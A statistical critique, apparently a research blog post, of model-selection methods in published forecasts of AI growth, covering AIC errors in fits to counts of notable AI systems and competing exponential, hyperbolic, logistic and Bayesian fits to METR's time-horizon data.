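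| Series | Reduced chi-squared, printed | AIC, printed | AIC implied with k = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All systems | 15.45 | 168.88 | 170.81 |
| Academia | 7.22 | 156.55 | 125.17 |
| Industry | 6.41 | 120.41 | 118.03 |
| Collaboration | 9.77 | 14.90 | 143.32 |

Jin and colleagues give no formula for LPPL, so k might not be seven. They cite Drożdż, Grümmer and colleagues, in *Log-periodic self-similarity*, who use a different version:

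F = xᵅ (A + B cos(ω ln x + φ)), where x is the time left until the critical date

This version lacks the usual formula's separate constant. Drożdż and colleagues also fix the frequency because, they argue, each oscillation should take half as long as the one before. That leaves five parameters, or six if the frequency is free. With five parameters, the AIC for all systems is 169.04, which is close to the printed 168.88 but differs by more than rounding error. The AIC for industry is 116.25, which is 4 below the printed value.

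No parameter count works for academia, since even the most favourable k gives only 137, and the collaboration scores would need almost as many parameters as data points. In both series, R squared suggests that the reduced chi-squared is more likely to be wrong than the AIC. The sum of squared deviations in each series can be calculated from the other curves' scores, and then used to find the R squared for any RSS. For collaborations, the printed AIC implies an R squared of 0.9993, which matches the table, while the printed reduced chi-squared implies 0.9940. For academia, the AIC implies 0.9978 and the reduced chi-squared 0.9987, while the table has 0.9979.

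The errors are therefore probably in the reduced chi-squared values. With seven parameters, these should be about 12.2 for academia and 1.15 for collaborations. The collaborations correction moves LPPL ahead of the logistic curve, which has a value of 2.68, whereas the printed 9.77 puts LPPL behind it.

### How large the lead is

When the curves are fitted to all systems, the multi-logistic curve's AIC is 0.33 lower than LPPL's. The evidence ratio is 1.2, and the Akaike weights are 54 per cent for the multi-logistic curve and 46 per cent for LPPL, so AIC does not clearly favour either. AIC also penalises extra parameters less than the other usual criteria do. *Fit Results and Outputs* lists both BIC and AIC among the statistics the software returns, but the paper reports neither BIC nor AICc. Both can be calculated from the printed AIC and the parameter count, which is taken here as seven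 for LPPL.

| Series | Curve | k | AIC | AICc | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All systems | Multi-logistic | 9 | 168.6 | 172.2 | 187.4 |
| | LPPL | 7 | 168.9 | 171.0 | 183.5 |
| Academia | Multi-logistic | 9 | 86.8 | 90.4 | 105.6 |
| | LPPL | 7 | 156.6 | 158.7 | 171.2 |
| Industry | Multi-logistic | 6 | 115.6 | 117.2 | 128.2 |
| | LPPL | 7 | 120.4 | 122.6 | 135.1 |
| Collaboration | Multi-logistic | 6 | 8.7 | 10.3 | 21.3 |
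| | LPPL | 7 | 14.9 | 17.1 | 29.6 |

For all systems, the order reverses. LPPL leads by 1.1 on AICc and 3.9 on BIC because the multi-logistic curve uses two more parameters for a slightly closer fit. But if the printed reduced chi-squared is right and the AIC is wrong, LPPL's AICc rises to 173.0 and the multi-logistic curve leads by 0.8 on AICc, though LPPL still leads by 1.9 on BIC.

The multi-logistic curve also leads in the other three series. In industry and collaborations, it fits better than LPPL with fewer parameters, and it leads by 5 to 8 points on AICc and BIC. Its lead is largest in academia, at more than 65 points, and would still be more than 30 even if the reduced chi-squared there were correct.

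The three smaller series are parts of the combined one, so the four wins are not independent. All the differences are also calculated as if errors were independent, which they are not in a running total, so they overstate the evidence for one curve over another.

### Where MAPE gives a different order

The multi-logistic curve is best by MAPE, as it is by the other scores, but MAPE ranks the remaining curves differently in three of the four series. In the all-systems series, it ranks the exponential curve above the logistic one. For industry and collaborations, it ranks the exponential above the quadratic, while the other three scores give the opposite order. For collaborations, it also ranks the logistic curve above LPPL, while AIC and R squared give the opposite order.

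The exponential's fixed start explains the first of these reversals. In the reconstruction, the exponential that starts at 1 in 1950 gives 14 systems for 1980, when the true total was about 24. An exponential with a free starting level gives only 3, because adjusting that level lets least squares fit the large recent totals more closely. For 2010, when the total was about 130, the free curve is closer, at 142 compared with 202 for the fixed one.

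The free exponential would have a MAPE of about 0.53, close to the logistic curve's 0.50. Their AICs are also close, so the fitted logistic curve was probably almost exponential over most of the period. The fixed exponential's better MAPE therefore comes from a restriction that makes it fit worse in the years when most of the systems appeared.

MAPE also separates the two leading curves more sharply than AIC does. On the data for all systems, the multi-logistic curve has an average error of 3 per cent and LPPL has one of 15 per cent, although their typical errors, measured in number of systems, are nearly equal. Most of the difference must come from years when the total was small. This is a good reason for a historian of early AI to prefer the multi-logistic curve, but it matters little for the forecast, because the first two waves contribute less than 5 per cent of the final plateau.

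The MAPE values for collaborations have another problem. At least 26 of the 60 data points fall before 1990, when the fitted curve is below 0.1 systems. For each of those years, the percentage error is undefined if the true total was zero and over 90 per cent if it was one or more. Errors that large in so many years would push the average far above the printed 0.0762. Jin and colleagues must have left some years out or adjusted them, but they do not explain how.

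### Equal fits with different futures

The multi-logistic and LPPL curves tie on all systems but describe opposite kinds of growth. The multi-logistic curve slows after 2024 and levels off, while the LPPL trend rises ever more steeply towards the critical date, which Filimonov and Sornette describe as a finite-time singularity.

In the version by Drożdż and colleagues, the count itself can become infinite at the critical date. The formula has no separate constant, so the exponent α must be negative for a positive total to keep rising towards that date, unless the whole rise is part of a single oscillation. The preferred curve in the paper on whether the technological singularity will come soon is therefore tied with a curve that contains a mathematical singularity. This tie undermines the use of the preferred curve's fit as evidence against such a date, though it is not evidence that one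 is coming.

Jin and colleagues report no critical date for any series, though it would be the most informative number in an LPPL fit. They also omit the exponent and the frequency, so readers cannot check whether the fit satisfies the limits that Filimonov and Sornette use to reject spurious results. Two of those limits follow from the theory. The exponent must be below 1 because the total probability of a crash cannot exceed 1, and above 0 because the logarithm of the price must stay finite, but neither reason applies to a count of AI systems.

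Drożdż and colleagues used the single cosine mainly as a convenient representation "to guide the eye", and remarked that fitting it strictly is typically not the best procedure. For some stretches of the stock market they replaced it with its absolute value, which looked better. They still extrapolated by decades, using data since 1800 and a fixed frequency to project a fall in American share prices around 2025 much larger than any before it.

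## Checking the assumptions behind the scores

The least-squares formula for AIC assumes that errors are independent and normally distributed, with the same spread at every data point. Running totals, such as the counts of notable AI systems, violate the assumptions of independence and equal spread. Each total includes all earlier additions, so if 1990 had five more systems than the trend predicts, every later total is also five too high until years with below-trend additions offset the surplus. The errors also tend to grow with the total. If systems appear independently at random, yearly additions follow a Poisson distribution and the standard deviation of a total is its square root, which is about 5 for a total of 24 and about 28 for a total of 770.

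A running total also cannot fall, so it looks smooth even when the yearly additions vary widely. The three-wave curve that Jin and colleagues fitted to all systems is typically off by 3.8 systems. If the yearly additions follow a Poisson distribution, the true trend would differ from the 2023 total by about 28. A curve that comes much closer than that probably fits accumulated noise as well as the trend.

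King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, measured how this affects fits to Ebola counts. They used an epidemic model that includes chance to simulate 39-week outbreaks, 500 at each of three levels of measurement noise. They then fitted a version without chance to the weekly new cases and to the running totals, and estimated R₀, the average number of people one case infects at the start of an outbreak.

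On average, both fits came close to the true R₀, but the uncertainty estimates were far less accurate for the fits to running totals. The 99 per cent intervals from these fits contained the true value only about 25 per cent of the time. These fits also badly underestimated the measurement noise, because the totals were so smooth.

The same overconfidence seems to affect published work. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* compares 16 estimates of R₀ and finds that the median interval was about 85 per cent narrower for the 11 that used running totals than for the five that used new cases. Those estimates came from different models, so the choice of data may not explain the whole difference. King and colleagues tested intervals, not rankings, but AIC uses the same likelihood, so it would also overstate the evidence.

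Accumulated noise can look like waves. Huang, Johansen and colleagues (1999), in *Artifactual log-periodicity in finite size data*, showed that adding up random noise strengthens its slow swings, and that the most likely false oscillation completes about one and a half cycles over the record. If all years from 1950 to 2023 were equally noisy, that cycle would last about 49 years. In 27 sequences of earthquake aftershocks, they traced almost all the apparent log-periodic oscillation to how the data were handled. The log-periodic form of the problem requires points spaced evenly in the logarithm of time, so it applies less directly to yearly counts of AI systems.

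### Four checks, in order

The first check is to plot the residuals against time. Independent errors change sign about every second point. Long runs above or below zero mean that errors persist or that the curve has the wrong shape.

Next, compute the lag-one correlation, which measures how closely each residual resembles the one before:

r₁ = Σ eₜeₜ₋₁ / Σ eₜ²

Here eₜ is the residual at date t. With 60 independent errors, r₁ falls between about −0.26 and 0.26 in 95 per cent of cases. A low value doesn't prove that the errors are independent, because a flexible curve fits some of the slow drift and lowers r₁.

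The correlation gives a rough idea of how much information the data hold. Suppose each error is ρ times the previous one plus a new random shock. Errors j steps apart then have a correlation of ρʲ. Adding up these correlations shows that the variance of an average is (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors. N points are therefore worth about

N(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent ones. *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (2025) uses this standard approximation to compare series fairly. To match the information in 2,000 independent points, it takes 3,000 points at ρ = 0.2 and 18,000 at ρ = 0.8.

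Jin and colleagues did not publish their residuals, so we have to assume a value of ρ for their fits. With ρ = 0.8, their 60 points carry about as much information as 6.7 independent points, fewer than the nine parameters of the three-wave curve. The exact formula for an average, in *Improving upon the effective sample size based on Godambe information* (2021), gives 7.6. Both formulas are only a guide for growth curves, though *SiZer for time series* (2007) confirms that positively correlated data also hold less information about a smooth trend.

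The printed scores allow a rough estimate of ρ for the three-wave curve. If the yearly additions are Poisson, the squared changes between successive residuals should add up to about 770, the total number of systems. The squared residuals add up to 14.46 × 51 = 737. The first sum divided by the second is roughly 2(1 − ρ), so ρ is about 0.5, and the 60 points carry about as much information as 20 independent ones. More erratic additions would lower this estimate of ρ, and steadier ones would raise it.

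A crude way to discount an AIC gap is to multiply the part that comes from the fit by the effective share of the data. The table does this for three of the multi-logistic curve's leads, again counting seven parameters for LPPL. A negative number means LPPL leads.

| Series and rival curve | AIC lead as printed | Lead if ρ = 0.5 | Lead if ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All systems, single logistic | 202.5 | 59.5 | 11.8 |
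| Academia, LPPL | 69.8 | 20.6 | 4.2 |
| All systems, LPPL | 0.3 | −2.6 | −3.5 |

The lead over the single logistic curve remains even at ρ = 0.8, but the lead of 0.3 over LPPL changes sign at both values of ρ. The last column is the least reliable, because AIC's penalty is derived for large samples and means little when there are more parameters than effective data points.

The third check avoids the discount by refitting every curve to the yearly additions. The expected addition for a year is the rise in the curve since the previous data point, μᵢ = f(tᵢ) − f(tᵢ₋₁). This also handles the 14 missing years, since μᵢ can cover a gap of several years. With Poisson counts nᵢ, the score becomes

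AIC = 2 Σ (μᵢ − nᵢ ln μᵢ + ln nᵢ!) + 2k

An offset cancels out of μᵢ, so it no longer counts as a parameter. If the additions vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, the negative binomial distribution that King and colleagues used can account for the extra scatter with one more parameter. The expected additions must also be positive, so a quadratic that dips, or an LPPL curve whose oscillations make the total fall, needs limits on its parameters. Fitting the totals by least squares did not impose these limits.

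Yearly additions can still have correlated errors, since a funding boom may last several years. King and colleagues found a similar problem when they fitted a stochastic model to weekly Ebola case counts. They simulated 500 outbreaks from each fitted model and compared the correlation between one week's count and the next in the simulations with that in the real data. In Guinea and Liberia, the real correlation was higher than in almost all the simulations, so the model was missing something. An analyst can run the same comparison on a fitted growth curve.

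The last step is to rank the curves again and compare only the order and the gaps with the old ones. Jin and colleagues do not report this test, although anyone can recover the yearly additions by subtracting each total from the next. Until someone runs it, the multi-logistic curve's narrow leads over LPPL in three of the four series are weak evidence.

### When a parameter has no effect

Even with independent errors, a penalty of 2 per parameter can be wrong. Akaike's result requires that the data can determine every parameter. The data cannot determine the midpoint and growth rate of a wave with zero height, or the frequency and phase of LPPL oscillations with zero amplitude.

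Statisticians call such formulas singular. According to *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012), neither AIC nor BIC can be used for them. The paper's examples include mixtures of normal distributions, which are sums of bell-shaped curves. The yearly additions of a multi-logistic curve also form such a sum, with one bell-shaped curve for each wave.

*Information-based inference for singular models and finite sample sizes* (LaMont and Wiggins, 2015) gives an example in which AIC's penalty is too small. The model describes a set of readings with known noise, at most one of which has a true value other than zero, and the analyst fits that reading's position and height. If every true value is zero, the fit picks the reading with the largest error. AIC's penalty is 2 for the height, or 4 if the analyst also counts the position. With 60 readings, the correct penalty is about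 13.6, because the fit has searched 60 places for a large chance error. Looking for a small extra wave at an unknown date involves a similar search.

More data at each position would not fix this, since LaMont and Wiggins show that AIC fails for singular models at every sample size. The penalty can also be too large. In another of their examples, a formula with nine parameters should be penalized as if it had about one when the true values lie at the singular point. The usual penalty is about right far from such points, where a wave is strong.

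This objection therefore doesn't apply to the third wave for all systems, which has a ceiling of 1,665, but it does apply to the second wave for collaborations, which has a ceiling of only four systems. Four systems could easily be published within a few years of each other by chance, yet in a running total they leave a permanent step that a logistic term fits well.

Breakpoints, dates at which a trend changes abruptly, need separate treatment. Nakajima and Ninomiya (2025), in *Akaike information criterion for segmented regression models*, derived the AIC penalty for estimating such a date. It is 6 if the curve jumps at that date, but the ordinary 2 if only the slope changes and the two segments meet. In one of their simulations, with 100 points and a single true jump, AIC chose too many breaks in 71 per cent of data sets with the ordinary penalty and in 23 per cent with the penalty of 6.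 BIC almost never chose too many, but it missed the real jump in 31 per cent. *The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean Problem* (2024) also reports that AIC often greatly overestimates the number of jumps in practice.

A penalty of 2 for the date of the change is thus defensible for an exponential curve whose doubling time changes once without a jump in level. But Nakajima and Ninomiya assume that the slope really changes. If it doesn't, the date has no effect and the curve is singular again.

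Even when LPPL's oscillations are real, its parameters can be hard to estimate. Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010), in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, fitted it to the 834 days before the Hong Kong stock market crash of 1987, keeping the best fit from 20,000 starting points. They then changed the parameters in different combinations and measured how quickly the fit worsened. The most sensitive combination had at least a billion times the effect of the least sensitive. Part of that difference depends on the parameters' units, but the critical date was among the parameters the data barely constrained.

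The simulation, which avoids the question of units, used 1,000 series generated from a true LPPL curve, with 94 per cent of each day's error carrying over to the next. Estimates of the critical date made about 60 trading days beforehand were accurate on average, but their standard deviation was about half the time left. A 95 per cent interval for a single series would therefore run from the day of the estimate to about 120 trading days later. LPPL's oscillations require a penalty larger than 2 per parameter, but its loosely constrained parameter combinations may require a smaller one, so the correct total penalty is hard to guess.

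LaMont and Wiggins calculate the missing penalty by simulation. They treat the fitted curve as the truth, generate new data from it, and measure how much better each refit matches its own data than fresh data from the same curve. To test whether a third wave is justified, an analyst can simulate many records from the best two-wave curve and fit both two and three waves to each. If the third wave often improves the fit as much as it did in the real record, the AIC gap is not evidence for a third wave.

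### The confidence band around the forecast

Jin and colleagues draw a 95 per cent band around their forecasts. They calculate the standard error of the curve at date xₜ as

S = √(σ̂² [1/n + (xₜ − x̄)² / Σ xᵢ²])

Here σ̂² is the residual variance, n is the number of data points and x̄ is the average date. The formula closely resembles the one for a straight line, but the straight-line formula has Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² in the denominator. Without subtracting x̄, the width of the band depends on whether the analyst numbers the years from 1 or uses calendar years. The formula also omits uncertainty in the curve's ceiling, midpoint or width, which accounts for most of the uncertainty in a logistic forecast.

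For all systems, with σ̂² = 14.46 and data for 1964 to 2023, as assumed earlier, the printed formula gives the 2040 forecast a band of ±1 system if the dates are entered as calendar years, or ±1.6 if they are numbered from 1 to 60. The correct formula for a straight line gives ±2.8.

A standard approximation for nonlinear curves uses J, the table of sensitivities from the Levenberg–Marquardt method:

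S = √(σ̂² gᵀ(JᵀJ)⁻¹g)

In this formula, g lists how much the forecast changes with each parameter. If only the third wave's ceiling, midpoint and width vary, the band in 2040 is plus or minus about 165 systems, about sixty times as wide as the straight-line band. Persistent errors widen it further, to plus or minus about 285 with ρ = 0.5 and 500 with ρ = 0.8. Jin and colleagues' combined curve and the sum of their separate curves differ by about 450 systems in 2040, which is also far outside their band.

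A bootstrap would replace the formula with repeated fitting. The analyst simulates yearly additions around the fitted curve, sums them into a running total, refits all the waves and records the forecast for 2040. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95 per cent of the forecasts form the band. Shuffling the residuals of the running total one by one would not work, because it would remove the persistence that makes the forecast uncertain.

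A profile likelihood instead shows which values of the third ceiling are consistent with the data, as already described for LPPL's critical date. With 60 independent errors, the 95 per cent interval includes every ceiling whose RSS is within 6.6 per cent of the lowest. If the points carry only as much information as 20 independent ones, the limit rises to 21 per cent, and with 7 it rises to about 75 per cent. For LPPL, *Modified Profile Likelihood Inference and Interval Forecast* adds a correction for the other estimated parameters. When several critical dates fit well, it treats them as separate scenarios and compares their likelihoods.

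## Comparing curves on measured AI capabilities

METR's time horizon is better for comparing curves than a running total is, because it measures ability and each AI system adds a separate point. But there are few points. Jin and colleagues had 60, while Kwa and colleagues had 12 and Ge and colleagues had 15.

### METR's case for an exponential curve

Kwa and colleagues used least squares to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon against release date, for models from GPT-2 in 2019 to o3 in April 2025. The horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95 per cent interval of 166 to 240 days. To get the interval, they resampled the task families, tasks and runs 10,000 times and refitted the line each time.

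The fit has an R squared of at least 0.96, depending on the data and method. Even so, individual errors can be large, because the series spans almost 12 doublings, from 2 seconds to 110 minutes. If the systems were spread evenly over that range, an R squared of 0.96 would leave a typical miss of 0.7 doublings, which is a factor of 1.6, or nearly five months of growth.

An appendix plots linear and hyperbolic alternatives and describes them as poor fits, but gives no scores. It rejects more flexible curves without fitting them, on the grounds that more parameters would probably overfit 12 points when an exponential curve fits so well with two. The worry is reasonable, but the high R squared doesn't show that another parameter would overfit. With 12 points, a third parameter lowers AICc if it cuts the RSS by 26 per cent, which is equivalent to raising R squared from 0.96 to 0.971.

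One of the rejected curves is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows:

log h = a + b·exp(c(t + d))

Here h is the horizon and t is the release date. The formula has four adjustable constants but only three free parameters, because changing d has the same effect as changing b. Counting four parameters would make the curve's AIC 2 points too high and its AICc 4.7 points too high.

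Kwa and colleagues dismiss the logistic curve because nobody can predict a plateau from data that show no levelling off. Ge and colleagues say that Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve in their METR paper and found its midpoint far in the future, but the current version of the paper reports no such fit.

It was already unclear whether growth sped up in 2024. The newest system, o3, was above the long-run trend (p = 0.006), and a fit to the 2024 systems alone gave a doubling time of 143 days. Kwa and colleagues had only seven frontier systems from 2024 and 2025, so they left a formal test for a change in slope to later work. The forecast depends heavily on the answer, since the long-run trend reaches a horizon of one working month around mid-2029, while the faster trend probably reaches it in 2027.

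They also checked whether the trend held for earlier systems. Their first data set covered only systems from 2023 onwards, on tasks of a minute or more, and gave a doubling time of 172 days. They then wrote 66 tasks that take people between 1 and 30 seconds, to measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The whole series gave a doubling time of 207 days, which is within the margin of error. This is some evidence for a steady trend, but GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 failed almost all the longer tasks, so the early data points, which strongly affect which curve fits best, depend on the short tasks.

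### A hyperbola against an exponential

In August 2025, after METR published its estimate for GPT-5, one analyst claimed online that a hyperbolic curve fitted the series better than an exponential. He tried a range of fixed values for the exponent q, fitting the scale and the critical date for each. With q = 1, the mean squared error was a third of the exponential's, and it kept falling until q reached 40. He preferred values up to 3, by analogy with physical systems, where such exponents are usually near 1. The critical date was 6 November 2025 for q = 1, 6 May 2026 for q = 2 and 15 November 2026 for q = 3.

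A second analyst read the code and found that it fitted the hyperbola to the raw horizons but the exponential to their logarithms, then scored both on the raw horizons. The table gives the total squared error for each combination. The units must be squared hours, because the refitted exponential gives a horizon of 2.25 at GPT-5's release and METR's estimate for GPT-5 is 2 hours 17 minutes.

| Curve | Fitted to | Total squared error |
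|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Logarithms | 1.29 |
| Hyperbola, q = 2 | Raw horizons | 0.209 |
| Exponential | Raw horizons | 0.107 |
| Hyperbola | Logarithms | about 6.9 |

On raw horizons, the exponential has about half the error of the hyperbola. Both curves have two fitted parameters, so penalizing parameters doesn't change their order. The size of the lead is less certain, because the second analyst first reported an error of 0.141 for the hyperbola with q = 2. With a dozen data points, the exponential would lead by 8 AIC points if the hyperbola's error is 0.209, and by 3 if it is 0.141.

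The original results already contained a hint of the mistake. A hyperbola grows at the rate q/(tc − t), so if the critical date tc moves away in proportion to q, the growth rate becomes nearly constant and the curve turns into an exponential. The fitted dates did move away this way. They were 29 May 2027 for q = 4 and 11 December 2027 for q = 5, a gap of 196 days, and the last few steps in q each added 193 to 196 days. A step of 196 days corresponds to growth at 1.86 a year, close to the 1.84 a year of the exponential fitted to raw horizons, so the better-fitting hyperbolas were approaching the exponential that they seemed to beat.

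The result for logarithms is less clear. The 6.9 also appears to be in squared hours, so it measures how badly the log-fitted hyperbola misses the largest horizons, not how well it fits the logarithms. The six horizons from METR's January 2026 table, used in the worked example above, allow a cleaner check. On base-2 logarithms, the best hyperbola with q = 2 has an RSS of 2.4, against 0.47 for the exponential, so the exponential's AIC is about 10 points lower. The hyperbola would also have reached infinity in April 2026.

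The first analyst accepted the correction and added it to the top of his post. He still thinks there are good reasons to expect a hyperbola, but says the data don't yet support one. The first of his critical dates passed that autumn. Claude Opus 4.5 came out later in November 2025, with a horizon of 320 minutes.

The correction also did not show that growth will stay exponential. The second analyst fitted a double exponential too, which was almost indistinguishable from the exponential by eye and had a similar error. An S-shaped curve with more parameters had a lower error. Compared with the exponential, the double exponential predicts much faster growth and the S-shaped curve much slower.

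### A logistic curve past its midpoint

Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that a plateau is about as well supported as exponential growth. Their work became a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons, in minutes, of the 15 systems that METR labels state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. The curve's midpoint was 6 June 2025, so on this curve growth had already begun to slow. They give no uncertainty interval for the date.

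METR's estimates for systems released around June 2025 were about two hours. The curve's ceiling is twice its height at the midpoint, so it must be about four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 passed that in November 2025, more than two months before the preprint appeared.

They also proposed a two-part formula that separates a system's basic ability from the effect of training it to reason step by step:

h = γ₁ · b(t) · (1 + γ₂ · r(t))

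Here b(t) is basic ability at release date t, and r(t) is reasoning quality, which is zero for systems without reasoning training. Ge and colleagues tried logistic curves, exponentials and splines (flexible curves made of joined polynomial pieces) for b and r. The parameter counts and typical misses in the next table are calculated from the formulas and the reported errors.

| Curve | Fitted to | Parameters | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
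|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Horizons in minutes | 3 | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Two-part logistic | Successes on tasks | 6 | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 2 | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Two-part spline | Successes on tasks | 14 | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Two-part exponential | Successes on tasks | 6, of which 4 matter | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

The errors can't be used to rank the curves, as Ge and colleagues concede. Only the logistic curve was fitted to the quantity in the error column, which gave it an advantage. Every error is also in-sample, and the parameter counts range from 2 to 14 for 15 systems. Even if the errors were comparable, the two-part logistic curve's lower error would not make up for the penalty on its extra parameters, and METR's exponential would be ahead by 0.3 on AIC and by almost 10 on AICc.

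The single logistic curve has a much larger lead, with an error one-twelfth that of METR's exponential. But in the dispute over the hyperbola, refitting the exponential to raw horizons also cut its error to a twelfth, from 1.29 to 0.107, on a series that ended with GPT-5. Most of the logistic curve's lead could therefore come from fitting raw horizons. The curve would probably keep some of its lead, because GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, one of the points that make it bend, was not in that earlier series. The missing comparison, which is simple to run, would fit an exponential to the same 15 horizons in minutes and calculate an AICc for both curves.

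Fitting in minutes also means that the latest systems largely decide the midpoint, and only five of the 15 came out in 2025.

The two-part logistic curve has a midpoint of 21 November 2024 for basic ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning, but both dates are poorly supported. Every system in the series after October 2024 has reasoning training, except possibly Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the estimated slowdown in basic ability comes almost entirely from systems in which the formula has to separate basic ability from reasoning. The midpoint for reasoning is more than six months after the last data point, and Sandberg and colleagues found that such early logistic fits tend to put the midpoint too soon.

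Ge and colleagues support the formula with a theorem about a product of k logistic curves whose midpoints are α apart. Between the first and last midpoints, the product is roughly

f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²)

where x is time. Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives a growth rate of k − x/α, which falls steadily as one component after another levels off. The theorem thus shows how overlapping technologies can keep growth going for a long time, but growth slows throughout. METR's series seems to have sped up around 2024. The fitted formula can reproduce a speed-up because reasoning starts from zero and multiplies what was there before, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

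The paper's most useful contribution may be its question about breakthroughs. If reasoning training accounts for the recent growth, a forecast of further exponential growth assumes that an equally productive breakthrough will follow. Ge and colleagues say that only knowledge of the field can settle whether one will, and they describe continued exponential growth as plausible too. Their critics have been less even-handed. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists the paper first among forecasts that expected a trend to level off too early, ahead of repeated predictions that solar power was about to stop growing.

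### Four trends in one Bayesian analysis

A fair comparison needs the same data, the same measure of error and the same method of fitting for every curve. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, came much closer to this. The analysis goes back to the successes and failures on individual tasks and fits everything at once. Its formula has the same form as the one behind the ECI, with tasks in place of benchmarks:

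p(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the AI system's ability, b is the task's difficulty and a is the slope. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time humans take, with a random amount added for each task. Moss estimates that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI systems as an average task 4.7 times as long.

In Moss's analysis, a system's ability follows a trend over time, plus a random amount for each system. Moss tried four trends and left the rest of the analysis unchanged. A linear trend in ability means exponential growth in the time horizon. The dates are mean forecasts, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets. Some forecasters use a horizon of 125 years as a threshold for automated coding.

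| Trend in ability | Parameters | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028–May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031–Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | 3 | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027–Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028–Mar 2032) |
| Power law | 3 | Jan 2028 (May 2027–Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028–Jan 2033) |
| Saturating | 4 | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss compared the trends by the expected log predictive density from leave-one-out cross-validation, or ELPD-LOO:

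ELPD-LOO = Σ ln p(yᵢ | all results except yᵢ)

For each result yᵢ, the analyst calculates the log probability that the formula would assign to yᵢ if it were fitted to all the other results, then adds these up to get a score, where higher is better. The score needs no separate penalty for parameters, because a curve that fits noise predicts the left-out results badly. Software normally estimates the score from a single fit instead of refitting thousands of times.

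The four scores differ by at most about 6 points. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), is 0.067 for all four. Moss concludes that the trends fit equally well.

Multiplying ELPD-LOO by −2 puts it on the scale of AIC, so a gap of 6 points corresponds to 12 points of AIC. Under Burnham and Anderson's rule of thumb, the lower-ranked curve would have essentially no support. But whether the gap is negligible depends on its standard error. If dᵢ is the difference between two curves on result i, the standard error of the total over n results is √(n × the variance of dᵢ). With 3,000 results and a standard deviation of 0.1, for example, the standard error would be 5.5, so a lead of 6 would be barely more than one standard error. The relevant standard error is that of the difference, not each curve's own, which is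 usually much larger because some results are hard to predict under any curve.

A more serious problem is that the score hardly tests the trend. ELPD-LOO normally leaves out one result at a time. Because the analysis lets each system's ability depart from the trend, the system's remaining results determine its estimated ability almost completely. All four trends then give nearly the same prediction for the missing result, so a near-tie was to be expected whichever trend was right. Leaving out whole systems would be a better test, because the prediction would have to come from the trend, though with so few systems it might not separate the trends either.

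Tomas Korenblit, a data science student who extended the analysis, shows that the score can be decisive when each result bears directly on the question. He asked which distribution best describes the variation in the times people take on the same task. A Student-t distribution, which allows for extreme values, beat the log-normal by 67 points and the Weibull by 122. He also fitted a trend with two straight segments, which broke in early 2024 and was nearly eight times as steep afterwards. When he combined this trend with a single straight line, using weights chosen for their predictions, the two-segment trend got 64 per cent of the weight, which he calls a lean and not a clear win.

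Moss also tried a trend that, like a hyperbola, becomes infinite at a finite date. The estimate of that date barely changed from Moss's initial assumption, so the data contained almost no information about the date.

A METR researcher replied that the comparison used only data from the Time Horizon 1.1 suite. He expected a linear trend or a slightly accelerating power law to fit best over the whole period since 2019. Moss refitted all four trends to the merged data and found an even smaller spread in scores, of about 3 points. But the older systems add a visible kink that a single smooth trend fits poorly, so the similar scores do not mean that any of the four trends is adequate.

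Another disagreement concerned the horizon at 80 per cent success. Moss distinguishes the chance of success on a task of typical difficulty for its length from the chance on a randomly chosen task of that length. The horizon is much shorter for the random task, because hard tasks lower the average more than easy ones raise it. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimates 42 minutes, while Moss estimates about 110 minutes for the typical task and 5 for the random one.

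Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built his own Bayesian version. He agreed with using random tasks but got 80 per cent horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspects that Moss's figure for the spread in difficulty includes errors in the human times, because METR's staff only estimated many of those times. By his count, people have completed only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks. This dispute affects the level of the series much more than its shape. In Moss's forecasts, switching from typical to random tasks delays the 125-year horizon by about a year on the accelerating trends and 1.7 years on the linear one.

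### Errors in the horizons themselves

Both Kwa and colleagues and the analysts who argued over the hyperbola treated each system's horizon as a known number, although its uncertainty is large. A comment on *How to game the METR plot* cites an interval for a single estimate that runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the upper end is about 11 times the lower.

The systems share much of that uncertainty because they attempt the same tasks. A suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every horizon. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope than in any single horizon. They calculate that halving every horizon would delay the arrival of a one-month horizon by only about 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years. Errors that differ between early and late systems are the ones to worry about when choosing between curves.

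SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, shows how much such errors can change the estimated doubling time. Kwa and colleagues computed horizons from it and got a doubling time of about 70 days, half of what their own tasks gave for 2024. Annotators estimated the human times for SWE-bench, and they put the easiest group of problems at under 15 minutes. Four of those problems took METR's contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Underestimating the easy problems shortened the horizons of the weaker systems most. Between Claude 3 Opus and o1, the horizon grew by 2.6 doublings on METR's tasks and by 5.9 on SWE-bench.

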